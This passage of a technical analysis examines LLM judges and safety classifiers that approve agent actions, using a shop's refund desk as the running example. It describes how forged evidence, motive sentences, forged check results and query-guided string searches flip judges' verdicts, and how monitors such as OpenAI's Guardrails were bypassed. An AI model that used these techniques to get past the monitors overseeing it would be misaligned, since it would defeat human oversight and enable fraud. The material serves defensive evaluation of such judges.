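Dreadnode warns that cost and the risk of prompt injection are highest when the judge receives the full session. A one-sentence summary leaves less room for hostile text than a whole web page does, but a language model writes it after reading the page, so an attacker may be able to influence the summary too.

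### What the judge gains and loses by reading less

Anthropic tested other inputs before settling on this one. Adding the agent's messages and the tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's own account of what it is doing. Showing the classifier only tool calls, without the user's messages, gave the fewest false allows but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic does not publish the rates for these variants. It is reasonable to infer from the design that it adds protection against injection, but the comparison concerned overeager agents and did not measure that protection.

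Caldwell and colleagues at Dreadnode published a fuller comparison. They used sessions in which agents ran security tests on tasks designed to tempt them beyond what the client had permitted. Five professional testers labelled 4,897 tool calls and found that 7.7% were out of bounds. Eight models then judged every call under the five settings. The median judge caught 0.5% of the violations when it saw only the general rules and the proposed call. When the judges could also read the user's request, they caught between 60% and 94%.

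Without the user's messages, Anthropic's classifier blocked too much, while Dreadnode's judges in *ScopeJudge* blocked almost nothing, probably because their defaults differed. Anthropic's classifier treats whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Dreadnode's judges had only generic ground rules, which few of the calls broke. Both the classifier and the judges needed the user's request to determine which actions were authorised.

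Extra context helped some judges and harmed others. GLM-5.2 caught 79% of violations with the request alone, 87% with earlier calls added, and 86% with the full session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 81% with the request alone to 44% with the full session. It also became less likely to flag legitimate calls, so the longer transcript seems to have made it more likely to allow calls in general. Each figure comes from a single run with no attack on the judge. Caldwell and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on the benefit of extra context, since a poisoned output could make some of that context misleading.

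The main drawback of removing tool outputs is that the classifier loses *provenance*, the knowledge of where a value came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent wants to cancel a particular job on a shared computer cluster. If the user never named the job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback. It also warned in its launch announcement for auto mode that the classifier may allow a risky action if it lacks context about the user's environment.

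The drawback is greater for the shop, because a judge that cannot see the order record may have no way to notice that a 400-euro refund is wrong when the kettle cost 40. Posting passwords to a stranger is plainly wrong without any such record. The shop's software could read the price from the record and give the judge only that number, without the customer's text. Anthropic has moved in this direction for code and now supplies the classifier with facts such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

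The shop also cannot simply copy Anthropic's choice to keep the user's messages, because the user at the refund desk is the customer. If the shop's software puts the customer's messages in the part of the judge's input meant for the user's wishes, the judge reads the attacker's text in full and in the most trusted position. Other inputs need the same scrutiny. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, an independent note on the product, reports that the classifier also reads a project's file of standing instructions. If that is right, anyone who can edit the file can insert text that the judge will read.

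### Multiplying the chances

An attack through the note needs three things to go right. The message has to steer the agent into proposing the harmful refund. The agent then has to copy the hostile text into the call without rewriting it so heavily that it stops working. Finally, the text has to mislead the judge. If *S*, *C* and *M* stand for these events, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(S)\;P(C \mid S)\;P(M \mid S, C).$$

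With illustrative chances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, the result is 0.015, or 1.5%. The middle factor, the chance that the text survives the agent's rewriting, depends on the text and on what the judge reads. An agent that summarises a message will probably drop an oddly formatted passage but keep a plain claim such as "a manager approved this", so forged evidence should survive more often than an instruction. If the judge reads the customer's message directly, the middle factor becomes 1 and the same attack succeeds 3% of the time.

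The forged receipt can work without any hostile text in the call. It only has to steer the agent into requesting a refund that looks ordinary, which the judge then has to allow. If the judge cannot see the price and allows nine in ten such refunds, the attack succeeds 27% of the time.

The 1.5% is also unreliable because of how the formula's last factor is measured. That factor is the chance that a text misleads the judge, given that it has already steered the agent and survived the copying. An operator who tests the judge separately instead measures the chance that a text from the test set misleads it. The two chances are equal only if success against the agent gives no information about success against the judge.

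Suppose the shop tries 100 attack texts. Thirty steer the agent, and half of those survive the copying. Ten of the 100 mislead the judge when testers show them to it directly. If steering the agent and misleading the judge are unrelated, about three texts do both, and about half of those survive, which gives the 1.5%. But if all ten texts that mislead the judge also steer the agent, and half of them survive, five get through, or 5%. If all ten survive, the rate is 10%. The separate measurements are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 in every case. The true rate could also be below 1.5% if whatever makes a text persuasive to the agent makes it suspicious to the judge.

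Published figures for Codex show that multiplying the attack success rate without a reviewer by the reviewer's miss rate can greatly underestimate how often attacks succeed with the reviewer on. Trajectory Labs' attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time without the sandbox and the reviewer, and the reviewer missed 0.7% of the synthetic injections in the headline test by Trębacz and colleagues. Multiplying these rates gives a predicted success rate of 0.13% with the reviewer on, but Anthropic reports 5.83%, more than forty times as much. Using the reviewer's 9.8% miss rate across all categories raises the prediction to only 1.9%.

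Shared weaknesses are only one possible explanation for the gap. The reviewer receives only requests to leave the sandbox, so some of the attacks may never have reached it. The attacks also differed from the synthetic cases that OpenAI used. Whatever the cause, an operator has to attack an agent and its judge together to learn how well the combination resists.

### Weaknesses that agent and judge share

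Claude Code's classifier is a Claude model, OpenAI's reviewer is a Codex agent, and Google built Chrome's Critic with Gemini, the same family as the agent it checks. Models from one company are likely to share much of their training, so text that exploits something in that training may work on both the agent and the judge.

In *Same Model, Different Hat*, McCauley and Schulz (2025) demonstrated an attack on both at once. They work for HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in showing that free safeguards fall short. They attacked Guardrails, a framework OpenAI had released four days earlier for checking a model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. It is separate from Codex's Auto-review. A judge in Guardrails gives a confidence score that an item is an attack, and ordinary code blocks the item if the score reaches a threshold, 0.7 in the recommended settings.

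In one test, an agent fetched a web page containing an instruction to leak a secret. The judge reported 95% confidence that the page was malicious, and Guardrails blocked it. McCauley and Schulz then added text to the page that gave the judge false information about the check. The judge's reported confidence fell below the threshold, so Guardrails let the page through, and the agent followed the instruction and tried to send the secret out.

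They used the same method on the framework's jailbreak detector. To see what had changed, they lowered the real threshold to 0.6, and Guardrails blocked the attack again. The judge had therefore still flagged the text, but with a score just low enough to pass under the normal settings. The attacker could not change the threshold, which was set in ordinary code, but he could influence the score, because it came from a model that had read his text.

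McCauley and Schulz conclude that if a model is vulnerable to prompt injection, a judge built on it will be too. Their demonstration supports the weaker claim that a judge can be misled by the same text as the agent. They tested only one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and report no success rate over repeated attempts, so they don't show how often this would happen. A judge may also be harder to mislead than an agent that runs on the same model. Parker points out that Chrome's Critic has less context than the agent but a simpler job, since it only has to approve or reject an action.

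Anthropic makes a similar argument when it claims that its defences "compound". An injection has to get past a scan of the tool outputs and steer the agent, and the resulting call must then look safe to a classifier that never saw the injected text. Keeping that text from the classifier is an advantage over the Guardrails setup, where the judge read the hostile page itself. A text that works on the agent should then be less likely to work on the classifier too, even if both are Claude models. The separation protects the classifier less when the agent copies the hostile text into a parameter, and not at all when the harmful call looks like something the user wanted.

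## What does a one-word verdict at low temperature prevent, and what does it leave open?

At the refund desk, the judge has read a call for 400 euros, with a note claiming a manager approved it. The shop cannot keep the note from the judge, but it can restrict the judge's answer. Suppose it tells the judge to reply with one word, "allow" or "deny", and sets the judge's temperature close to zero. *Temperature* controls how randomly a model picks its next token. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable one.

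### What the restriction removes

A one-word verdict keeps the judge from passing on injected instructions or private data in an explanation that other parts of the system may read. If the shop sends explanations back to the agent, a customer can write a note that gets the judge to repeat an instruction in its explanation. The agent would then receive the customer's words from a component it has good reason to trust. Similarly, a judge whose input includes the order record might quote a delivery address in its explanation, and the agent might pass that address on to whoever is typing.

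Free text also needs interpreting. Software that searches the answer for "allow" would approve "I cannot allow this refund". A more careful program would still have trouble handling "allow, provided the manager confirms", because nobody will ask the manager. If the model must answer with one of two words, the software only has to compare the answer with two fixed strings.

Low temperature makes the judge much less likely to change its verdict when the same input is resubmitted. At a high temperature, the judge may deny a refund and then allow the identical refund a minute later. An agent that retries after each denial will then eventually get a harmful call through, even if nobody has misled the judge.

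When the judge returns only "deny", the shop's staff can't see what it objected to, and the agent gets no hint about what to change. The judge also can't work through a difficult case in writing before it answers, which is why Anthropic added a reasoning stage after its one-token stage. A shop could keep the explanation from the agent by letting the judge reason privately and passing on only the final word. This makes the judge slower, and an attacker can try to slow it further.

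### When the judge gives neither word

The judge may ignore the instruction and begin a sentence, or return nothing because the server timed out. The software should then deny the refund, which engineers call *failing closed*, rather than allow it, which they call *failing open*. Claude Code and Codex both fail closed when a review gives no usable verdict.

If the shop failed open, an attacker would no longer have to convince the judge that the refund was legitimate, because any text that confused it into an unusable answer would get the refund approved. Failing closed lets a rival block honest refunds by causing the same confusion. Asking the judge again after a timeout is reasonable, but the software needs to limit retries because each one is another chance to get "allow".

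Some serving software can force a valid verdict by letting the model choose only between the listed tokens. This can hide the fact that the judge was unlikely to give either verdict. Suppose the judge gives 94% of its probability to the start of some other answer, 4% to "allow" and 2% to "deny". With the restriction in place, it returns "allow", even though the two verdicts together had only 6% of the probability. Software that can read these probabilities should treat such a case as no verdict and deny the action.

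This should be rare with ordinary inputs. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li and colleagues gave 1,000 unattacked prompts to five models acting as yes-or-no judges, and every answer began with "yes" or "no". They did not test enforced output formats, so their results do not show how much forcing the answer helps or hurts under attack.

### The effect of temperature on one verdict

Before a model picks a token, it computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token it knows. The *logit gap* is the score for "deny" minus the score for "allow":

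$$F = z_{\text{deny}} - z_{\text{allow}}.$$

The larger *F* is, the more strongly the judge favours denial. To turn the scores into probabilities, the software divides each one by the temperature *T*, takes the exponential, and scales the results so that they add up to 1. If only two words are possible, this gives

$$P(\text{allow}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{allow}}/T}}{e^{z_{\text{allow}}/T} + e^{z_{\text{deny}}/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{F/T}}.$$

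At temperature zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the word with the higher score. The verdict then depends only on whether *F* is positive or negative.

Suppose the judge is fairly suspicious of the 400-euro refund and *F* is 2. At *T* = 1, it allows the refund with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 11.9%. If the agent submits the identical call ten times and the judge answers afresh each time, the chance that at least one goes through is

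$$1 - (1 - 0.119)^{10} \approx 72\%.$$

At *T* = 0.2, the exponent rises from 2 to 10, and the chance of success per try falls to about 0.005%. An attacker with ten tries has about a 0.05% chance of succeeding at least once, and would need roughly 15,000 tries for a 50% chance.

Now suppose the claim about the manager lowers the judge's *F* from 2 to −1. The judge then allows the refund 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 99.3% of the time at *T* = 0.2.

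| Logit gap for the 400-euro refund | Chance of "allow" at *T* = 1 | At *T* = 0.2 | At *T* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = 2 (the judge is suspicious) | 11.9% | 0.005% | 0% |
| *F* = 0.2 (the judge is nearly undecided) | 45.0% | 26.9% | 0% |
| *F* = −1 (the note has worked) | 73.1% | 99.3% | 100% |

Low temperature suppresses chance errors, but it also makes an attack repeatable once the text has pushed *F* below zero. At *T* = 1, the judge would stop about one in four of these refunds by chance. At *T* = 0.2, it would stop about one in 150, so an attacker who has found a note that works can rely on it. Temperature is applied only after the judge has processed the whole input and computed *F*, so no choice of *T* can turn a negative *F* positive.

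Low temperature also gives less protection to the undecided judge in the middle row. With a gap *F* of 0.2 and a temperature *T* of 0.2, at least one of ten identical tries succeeds about 96% of the time. Low temperature protects against lucky tries only if the gap is large compared with the temperature, and an attacker can shrink the gap without closing it.

Resubmitting a call with different wording can still succeed, because each version of the note gives the judge a new input and so a new *F*. Suppose that *F* is normally distributed across rewordings, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3% of the versions would then push *F* below zero. At temperature zero, the judge always allows those versions and always denies the rest. If the versions are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of a hundred will work. The shop has to limit the number of attempts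 to prevent this.

Temperature zero also affects honest customers. If the judge misreads a genuine 40-euro refund and *F* comes out positive, the same call will fail on every retry, whereas at a high temperature a retry would sometimes succeed.

### Why temperature zero is not perfectly repeatable

A judge at temperature zero can give different verdicts on the same refund call, even with the same model and settings, although in theory the same input should always get the same verdict.

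Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, explains how this affects models on shared servers. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions. The refund call may share a batch with three other requests the first time and with thirty the next. Each batch would give the same result if the server ran it again, but the shop can't control which batch its call joins.

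These differences are tiny, and they change the verdict only when the top two scores are almost equal. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists judging by language models among the uses where people wrongly assume that temperature zero makes outputs reproducible. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that variation in token probabilities across several kinds of processor and batch size was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. At *T* = 1, that middle range corresponds to a logit gap between about −1.4 and 1.4.

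The refund with *F* = 2 lies outside this range, so rounding should not affect its verdict. If an attacker gets *F* very close to zero and can resubmit, the judge might deny a call and then allow the same call on a later try, so he doesn't quite have to cross the boundary.

A one-word verdict is less exposed to rounding errors than a long answer because only one token can flip. If a judge reasons first, a flipped token early on can lead to a different argument and conclusion. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports how much accuracy varied between server set-ups. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of a small model that writes long chains of reasoning had a standard deviation of 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the number of processors and the batch size. For a model of similar size that wasn't trained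 to reason this way, it was at most 2 points. The gap is consistent with this explanation, although the models also differ in other ways.

One test run per case is therefore too few for an operator. If a judge denies a harmful refund in four runs out of five, the case is close to the boundary between denial and approval, and an attacker needs to do little more to get the refund approved.

### Text that moves the judge across the boundary

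So far the shift from *F* = 2 to *F* = −1 has been an assumption. *AdvJudge-Zero*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026, measured how easily short texts can cause such shifts in judges that answer with one word.

Li and colleagues start from the way a model computes the gap. When the model is about to produce its first word, its last layer holds a long list of numbers, **h**, that depends on everything it has read. The score for each possible word is a weighted sum of these numbers. The gap between two words is therefore also a weighted sum:

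$$F = (\mathbf{w}_{\text{no}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{yes}})^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b.$$

Here **w** stands for the fixed weights of each word and *b* is a constant. In effect, a flat boundary divides the space of possible **h**, and the judge's answer depends on which side the input falls. An attacker only has to find text that moves **h** across that boundary.

Each judge saw a question, a proposed answer and the correct answer, and had to reply "yes" if the two answers matched. Li and colleagues used each judge's own predictions to find short, natural-looking strings that turned a correct "no" into "yes". They tested each of six general-purpose models on four sets of questions.

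When a string replaced the entire answer, the judges wrongly approved more than 90% of the cases in 22 of the 24 combinations. A case counts toward that figure if at least one string in a large collection works. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrongly approved at least one of 936 strings on 99.85% of the problems in one mathematics set. The string that had worked most widely in the search succeeded on 32.7% of the same problems. Across all single-string tests, the median success rate was 30.3%. An attacker with one try at the refund desk should expect something like the single-string rates, while one who can try hundreds of variants gets closer to the rates for the whole collection.

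Replacing the whole answer also has no real counterpart at the refund desk, because if the attacker's text replaced the call, there would be no refund to approve. The harmful amount has to stay in the call, and his text can only go beside it in the note. In a second experiment, which is closer to this case, the researchers left a wrong answer in place and added a string at the end.

| Judge | Wrong approvals when a string replaces the answer | When a string follows a wrong answer |
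|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge (trained to grade mathematics) | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |

Each figure is an average over the four sets of questions, and each again counts a case as a successful attack if at least one of several hundred or more strings works. The judges approved at most 2% of the wrong answers when no string was appended. Two other judges, trained specially for this kind of grading, approved none of the wrong answers that had a string appended.

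The drop from the middle column to the last is large, and largest for the Qwen and Gemma models. This is probably because seeing a wrong answer gives the judge evidence against approval, which the string has to outweigh. In terms of the gap, *F* starts further from zero. A judge that can see both the 400-euro amount and the 40-euro price should benefit in the same way.

Removing strange-looking text would stop only some of these attacks. After the researchers discarded every string with special formatting marks or words related to the verdict, the rate for Omni-Judge on a separate collection fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. For Qwen3-30B, it fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also worked on that model. Both tests used the easier setting, in which the string replaces the answer.

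All of these judges graded correctness. Li and colleagues studied a model in training that stumbles on text its grader scores highly, which is a different problem from an outsider attacking a shop. They did not test commercial models or try to get harmful actions or content past a judge. Their results show that a one-word verdict can be easy to flip, but they do not measure the false-allow rate of a judge that checks refunds.

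*Auditing the Gatekeepers*, a Unit 42 post about the same tool, makes a much broader claim. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, the security company where the work began. The post describes the judges as security gatekeepers, claims a 99% success rate in bypassing their controls, and gives the example of a judge that switches from "block" to "allow" on prohibited content. It does not explain how Unit 42 calculated the 99%. The figure resembles the paper's rates for whole collections of strings that replace the answer, and the post's only chart comes from a set of mathematics problems. The paper explicitly excludes attempts to bypass safety filters.

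The post also says that the tool interacts with a model only as a user would, yet describes it as measuring the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores, which a customer at the refund desk can't see. Palo Alto Networks sells products against these attacks, so the narrower claims in the paper are safer to use. For text added beside something harmful, the paper's figures range from 0% to 58% on correctness judges, depending heavily on the model.

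### A judge that cannot write at all

Jev, a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI, restricts output further by generating no text. A developer gives it a question with a fixed set of options, and it returns a probability for each. An attacker therefore cannot get an instruction or a customer's address into its output, and the software never has to interpret a sentence.

In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested whether hostile text could still make Jev choose the wrong option. They took 510 cases from InjecAgent, a collection of prompt injections against agents. In each case, Jev saw a user's request, the actions taken so far and the latest tool result, and had to choose the next action from three options, one of which was the action the attacker wanted. The attacker could change only a designated part of the tool result.

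Jev chose the attacker's action in 9 cases, or 1.8%. The hostile text still had an effect in other cases, raising the average probability of the attacker's action by 0.043. The attack was weaker when it began with a phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Jev then never chose the attacker's action, and the average rise in probability shrank to 0.009. Wu and Lim do not know how Jev represents these phrases internally. Because the phrases weakened the attack, a test set full of familiar override phrases can make a judge look more robust than it is.

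The researchers then let the attacker revise the text 24 times for each case, keeping any version that raised the probability of the attacker's action. The average best probability rose from 0.043 to 0.084. A case counted as successful if Jev chose the attacker's action in at least three of five fresh calls. Successful cases rose from 9 to 18, which was still only 3.5% of cases. One case passed this test after 16 revisions but failed it after 24, so even five calls did not give a stable result for every case near the boundary.

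The attacks succeeded mostly where Jev's verdict had already been close. When the hostile text sat inside a longer document, the attack succeeded in all 12 cases where the safe options had led by at most 0.1, and in 1 of the 468 cases where they had led by more. This matches the logit-gap formula's prediction, but Wu and Lim looked for the pattern after the experiment, and 14 of the 18 successes involved the same attacker goal.

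A 3.5% success rate after a deliberate attempt to break the judge offers limited reassurance, because the attacker's search was small. It covered 72 combinations of fixed phrases and stopped after 24 revisions.

In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) found that common prompt injections changed none of Jev's correct answers in 10,240 paired tests. But automated searches of up to 2,000 queries per document, guided by the probabilities that Jev returned, changed 58 of 180 correct and confident answers (32%) on nine sets of documents. Half of the successful searches needed more than about 1,380 queries. A full 2,000-query search on an email takes about two minutes and costs about ten cents.

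The tasks differed from those of Wu and Lim. Most were simple questions about a document, such as whether a news report was about sport. But the 24 revisions in *Decision Hijacking* were too few to show what a patient attacker could do. The low success rate of its attacks is evidence that Jev resists ready-made attacks and brief adjustments to them, as Liu and colleagues also found.

They also searched for single texts that work on many documents. For each of the nine sets, they found one text using ten documents, then added it to others not used in the search. These texts changed the answer for 43% of the new documents, while neutral text changed none. An attacker can therefore do all the searching in advance and use the result on a new document without first making failed attempts on it.

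Two further tests come closest to judging tool calls. Jev read records of what an agent had done and decided whether the actions were safe. One text, placed inside a single tool output, changed the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe" for 9 of 30 new records from a benchmark called ATBench. With only 30 records, the true rate could be between 15% and 49%. On another benchmark, R-Judge, the equivalent text changed 1 of 30. The text that worked on ATBench was forged evidence about an earlier review and contained no command. Jev's inability to write anything did not prevent the attack, because the text it read could still change its verdict.

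### What scores give an attacker

Both searches against Jev depended on the probabilities, which showed whether a failed attempt had come close. A bare "deny" hides this, so a note that moved *F* from 2 to 0.1 looks the same as one that did nothing.

A verdict with two possible values gives the attacker at most one bit of information, and usually far less. If the judge denies 999 of 1,000 attempts, each verdict carries about 0.011 bits on average, because the attacker already expects a denial. Jev reports a probability in steps of 0.01, which has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits.

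Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proved a lower limit on the number of queries *N* that an attacker needs:

$$N \geq \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I}.$$

Here ε is the chance of failure that the attacker accepts, and *I* is the most information one answer can give him about what he wants to know. Halving *I* doubles the minimum number of queries. In the paper's experiments on seven language models, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred when they also saw the logits, and a few dozen when they saw the model's full reasoning. The models were writing ordinary text, not judging tool calls, so the exact numbers will not carry over to the refund desk, but the ordering probably will.

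Kaneko and Baldwin also found that lowering the temperature reduced the information leaked and increased the number of queries. The formula for the logit gap explains why this happens with a one-word judge. At *T* = 1, a note that moves *F* from 2 to 1 raises the chance of approval from 12% to 27%. An attacker who sees only verdicts can still notice the difference by submitting each version a hundred times and counting the approvals, which in effect measures the score. At temperature zero, both versions fail every time, so he learns nothing from the comparison. Low temperature therefore makes it harder for an attacker to learn from verdicts, in addition to its effect on luck.

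Hiding the score slows an attack but doesn't rule it out. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) reports attacks on models that read images as well as text. The attackers needed to see probabilities to force a particular wrong answer from the Qwen and Llama models, but not from GPT-4o mini or Claude Haiku 3.5. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) got past Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety classifiers with an automated attack that used only whether each attempt had been flagged. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) showed in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* that an outsider can also use a guardrail's visible decisions to build an imitation of it. The outsider can then study the imitation in private.

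Wu and Lim leave open whether applications should show scores, round them, or limit how often anyone can request them. Their data suggest that light rounding is not enough, since Jev already rounded to the nearest 0.01 and the search still found an improvement of at least one step in 59.8% of cases. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 would hide many of these small gains, but an attacker could still follow larger ones.

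The shop has little reason to show customers any score, but it has a reason to use the score itself. Instead of accepting whichever word the judge model gives the higher probability, its software can require a probability of at least 95% for "allow", calculated at *T* = 1. That corresponds to a logit gap *F* of about −2.9 or lower, so the note that moved *F* to −1 would no longer get the refund approved. The shop would also wrongly deny more refunds, and an attacker could aim for the new threshold, as McCauley and Schulz did with OpenAI's Guardrails. But the attacker would have to lower *F* further, and could not tell how much further without seeing the score.

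This protection works only if the attacker has no other way to see the scores. If the shop rents Jev, he can rent it too, write a question similar to the shop's, and run his search on his own account. He may not need a similar question. Liu and colleagues took the text they had found for each set of documents and tried it on the other eight, which all asked different questions. On average it changed 18% of the answers. One text, found with a question about computer science, changed between 90% and 100% of the answers on five other sets, which the researchers had never queried Jev about before. A shop that hides its scores and limits each customer to three attempts would still be exposed to a text prepared this way.

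## Are some kinds of judge harder to mislead than others?

The shop can choose between three kinds of judge for its refund desk. One is a general language model with the refund policy in its prompt, the approach Claude Code and Codex take. A general model can apply any policy the shop can put into words, and the shop can change the policy by editing a paragraph.

Another is a classifier trained only to filter text, which returns one label from a fixed list. Meta's Llama Guard 3 looks for categories of harmful content, and its Llama Prompt Guard 2 looks for injections and jailbreaks. Both are small enough to run on the shop's own computers. But Meta didn't design either one for refund policies, so the shop would probably have to train its own classifier on examples of good and bad refunds.

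The remaining kind is a *typed judge* such as Jev, which returns only probabilities for preset answers. The shop would write the questions, such as whether a refund exceeds the price paid, and ordinary code would compare the probabilities with thresholds the shop chose.

### The same attacks on eight systems

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, a paper of October 2026, Li and colleagues attacked all three kinds with the same texts. They tested Jev, Llama Guard 3, Prompt Guard 2 and five general models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of GLM, a family of models that anyone can download. The systems worked on four tasks:

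- *Moderation*: does a user's message ask a chatbot for something harmful?
- *Injection detection*: does a tool's output contain an instruction that tries to change the assistant's behaviour?
- *Routing*: should the assistant finish the user's task or take the action an attacker wants?
- *Phishing detection*: is an email phishing or legitimate?

The researchers wrote fifty attack variants and ran each one on the tasks it suited, with 100 cases per condition (50 in a few tests). They tested the two classifiers only where a single label could answer the question. A judge "flags" a case if it does anything other than let it pass, so a flagged message may be blocked or sent to a human reviewer.

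On moderation, every judge answered the questions that TypeSafe AI recommends for Jev. This keeps the comparison fair in one sense, but an operator who wrote a prompt for GPT-6 Astra might get better results from it. The general models also had to state probabilities in their answers, because the service that ran them did not provide their token probabilities. Li and colleagues warn that this may understate how robust those models are.

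Before any attack, each moderation and phishing case was sent twice more without changes. On moderation, Jev's decision changed 1% of the time, while the general models' decisions changed between 4.8% and 8.6% of the time. On phishing, Jev and Llama Guard 3 never changed their decisions, and the general models changed between 1.5% and 5.2% of theirs. Jev's score for the severity of a request changed in 75% of repeats, but rarely by enough to cross a threshold. If a judge changes 8% of its decisions without being attacked, an attack that succeeds 5% of the time may have had no effect.

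| Judge | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged | Flagged requests lost to the motive sentence | Phishing emails flagged | Flagged emails lost to two forged verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 9% | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 56% | 64% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 54% | 61% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 25% | 79% | 8–11% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 28% | 77% | 8–11% |
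| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 15% | 81% | 8–11% |

### Moderation: orders fail, a change of subject works

Telling a judge to approve a message rarely worked. Li and colleagues tried forged approvals, orders to ignore the question, and excuses such as a claim to be a researcher. None got any judge to approve more than 6% of the requests it had flagged. They treat the 6%, measured on GPT-6 Astra, as a small but real effect. But GPT-6 Astra changed 7.5% of its decisions when given the same case again, so much of that 6% could be noise.

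Jev accepts structured data as well as plain text, so an attacker can add a field that looks like the result of an earlier check. Eight forgeries of this kind got nothing past Jev on moderation, and two of them made it more likely to flag the content. Some of the eight worked on the general models, with success rates of up to 9% on GPT-6 Astra.

Adding one sentence that left the harmful request in place but asked only for a general explanation of why someone might make it, for a slide in a safety course, worked far better. GPT-6 Astra then let through 56% of the requests it had flagged, and Jev let through 9%. Given the sample sizes, the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 67% for GPT-6 Astra and from 3% to 15% for Jev, so sampling error does not explain the gap between them. Jev's range overlaps with those of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.1, however.

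Passing such a message isn't necessarily an error, because a chatbot that explains why people commit a crime, without explaining how, does little harm. Li and colleagues suggest that Jev scores the harmful request inside the message, while the general models score the answer that the message asks for. A general model that passes the message may therefore have answered the questions correctly. Whether it made a mistake depends on what the chatbot writes next, which Li and colleagues did not record.

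They also tested the two halves of the sentence separately. On the general models, asking for an explanation was enough, and mentioning the safety course alone had almost no effect. On the three GLM models, adding the course to the request for an explanation cut the attack's success rate by about half, perhaps because it marked the topic as dangerous. Jev let requests through only when both halves were present, but the request for an explanation fell only a little short on its own. It lowered Jev's average severity score from 2.53 to 2.23 on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 is the threshold for blocking, so a slightly stronger sentence might have brought the score below 2.

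### What Jev's caution costs

Jev flagged 27% of benign requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the general models. At a refund desk with 200 honest claims a day, these rates would mean 54 wrongly flagged refunds with Jev and 18 to 34 with a general model. Ordinary claims would probably cause fewer false alarms, because the benign requests in this test were designed to resemble harmful ones. On injection detection and phishing, Jev flagged no benign cases.

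Jev's extra caution had no benefit on unattacked requests. GPT-6 Astra also caught 79% of harmful requests, with 15% false alarms, and GLM-5.1 caught 89% with 12%. The caution helped only against the motive sentence, and how much it helped depends on the judge used for comparison. Suppose 100 harmful requests arrive with that sentence attached, and the sentence never causes a judge to catch a request it would otherwise have missed. About 65 would get past GPT-6 Astra, 28 past Jev and 25 past GLM-5.1. The sentence reverses a smaller share of Jev's flags than of GLM-5.1's, but GLM-5.1 flags more harmful requests when the sentence is absent, so about the same number would get past each.

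Jev does have an advantage if people review its uncertain verdicts. When the motive sentence was added, Jev let through 7 of the 79 requests it had flagged, but its confidence was low in all 7. A shop that sends low-confidence verdicts to its staff would have caught them. However, these 7 cases all came from one fixed sentence, so they are weak evidence about an attacker who deliberately tries to keep Jev's confidence high.

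Jev is also fast, with a median of 0.7 seconds per decision, compared with about 4 to 24 seconds for the general models. A shop could therefore run it on every call without a long delay.

### Phishing: the forgeries start to work

Li and colleagues took their emails from a public collection of 18,650 messages. Without an attack, Jev caught 62% of the phishing emails, about the same as the two GPT models and well below the GLM models. Llama Guard 3 caught 52% of the phishing emails and flagged 10% of the legitimate ones.

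The forged verdicts that had failed on moderation worked on emails. Jev let through 19% of the emails it had flagged when a forged result from a moderation check was added, 24% with a forged verdict from another moderation service, and 29% with both. The 29% figure comes from only 62 emails, so the true rate could be anywhere between 18% and 40%. The GPT models did about as badly as Jev, but the GLM models let through only 8% to 11% of the emails they had flagged.

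The success of a forged field depended heavily on what it claimed. Fields that gave a verdict on the email itself, such as a spam check result, got 10% or more of the flagged emails past Jev, compared with 3% to 5% for fields that only claimed authority, such as an administrator's approval. If refunds followed the same pattern, a customer who invented a clean fraud check result would be more likely to succeed than one who claimed that a manager had approved the sum.

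The largest effect in the study was on Llama Guard 3. Adding a sentence that called the email a training example made it miss 62% of the phishing it had flagged. It would then catch only about 20 of every 100 phishing emails. The same sentence had no effect on Jev and made the general models miss between 0% and 28% of the phishing they had flagged. Prompt Guard 2 cannot detect phishing, so it was tested on injections instead. A similar sentence raised the share of injections it flagged from 66% to 100%.

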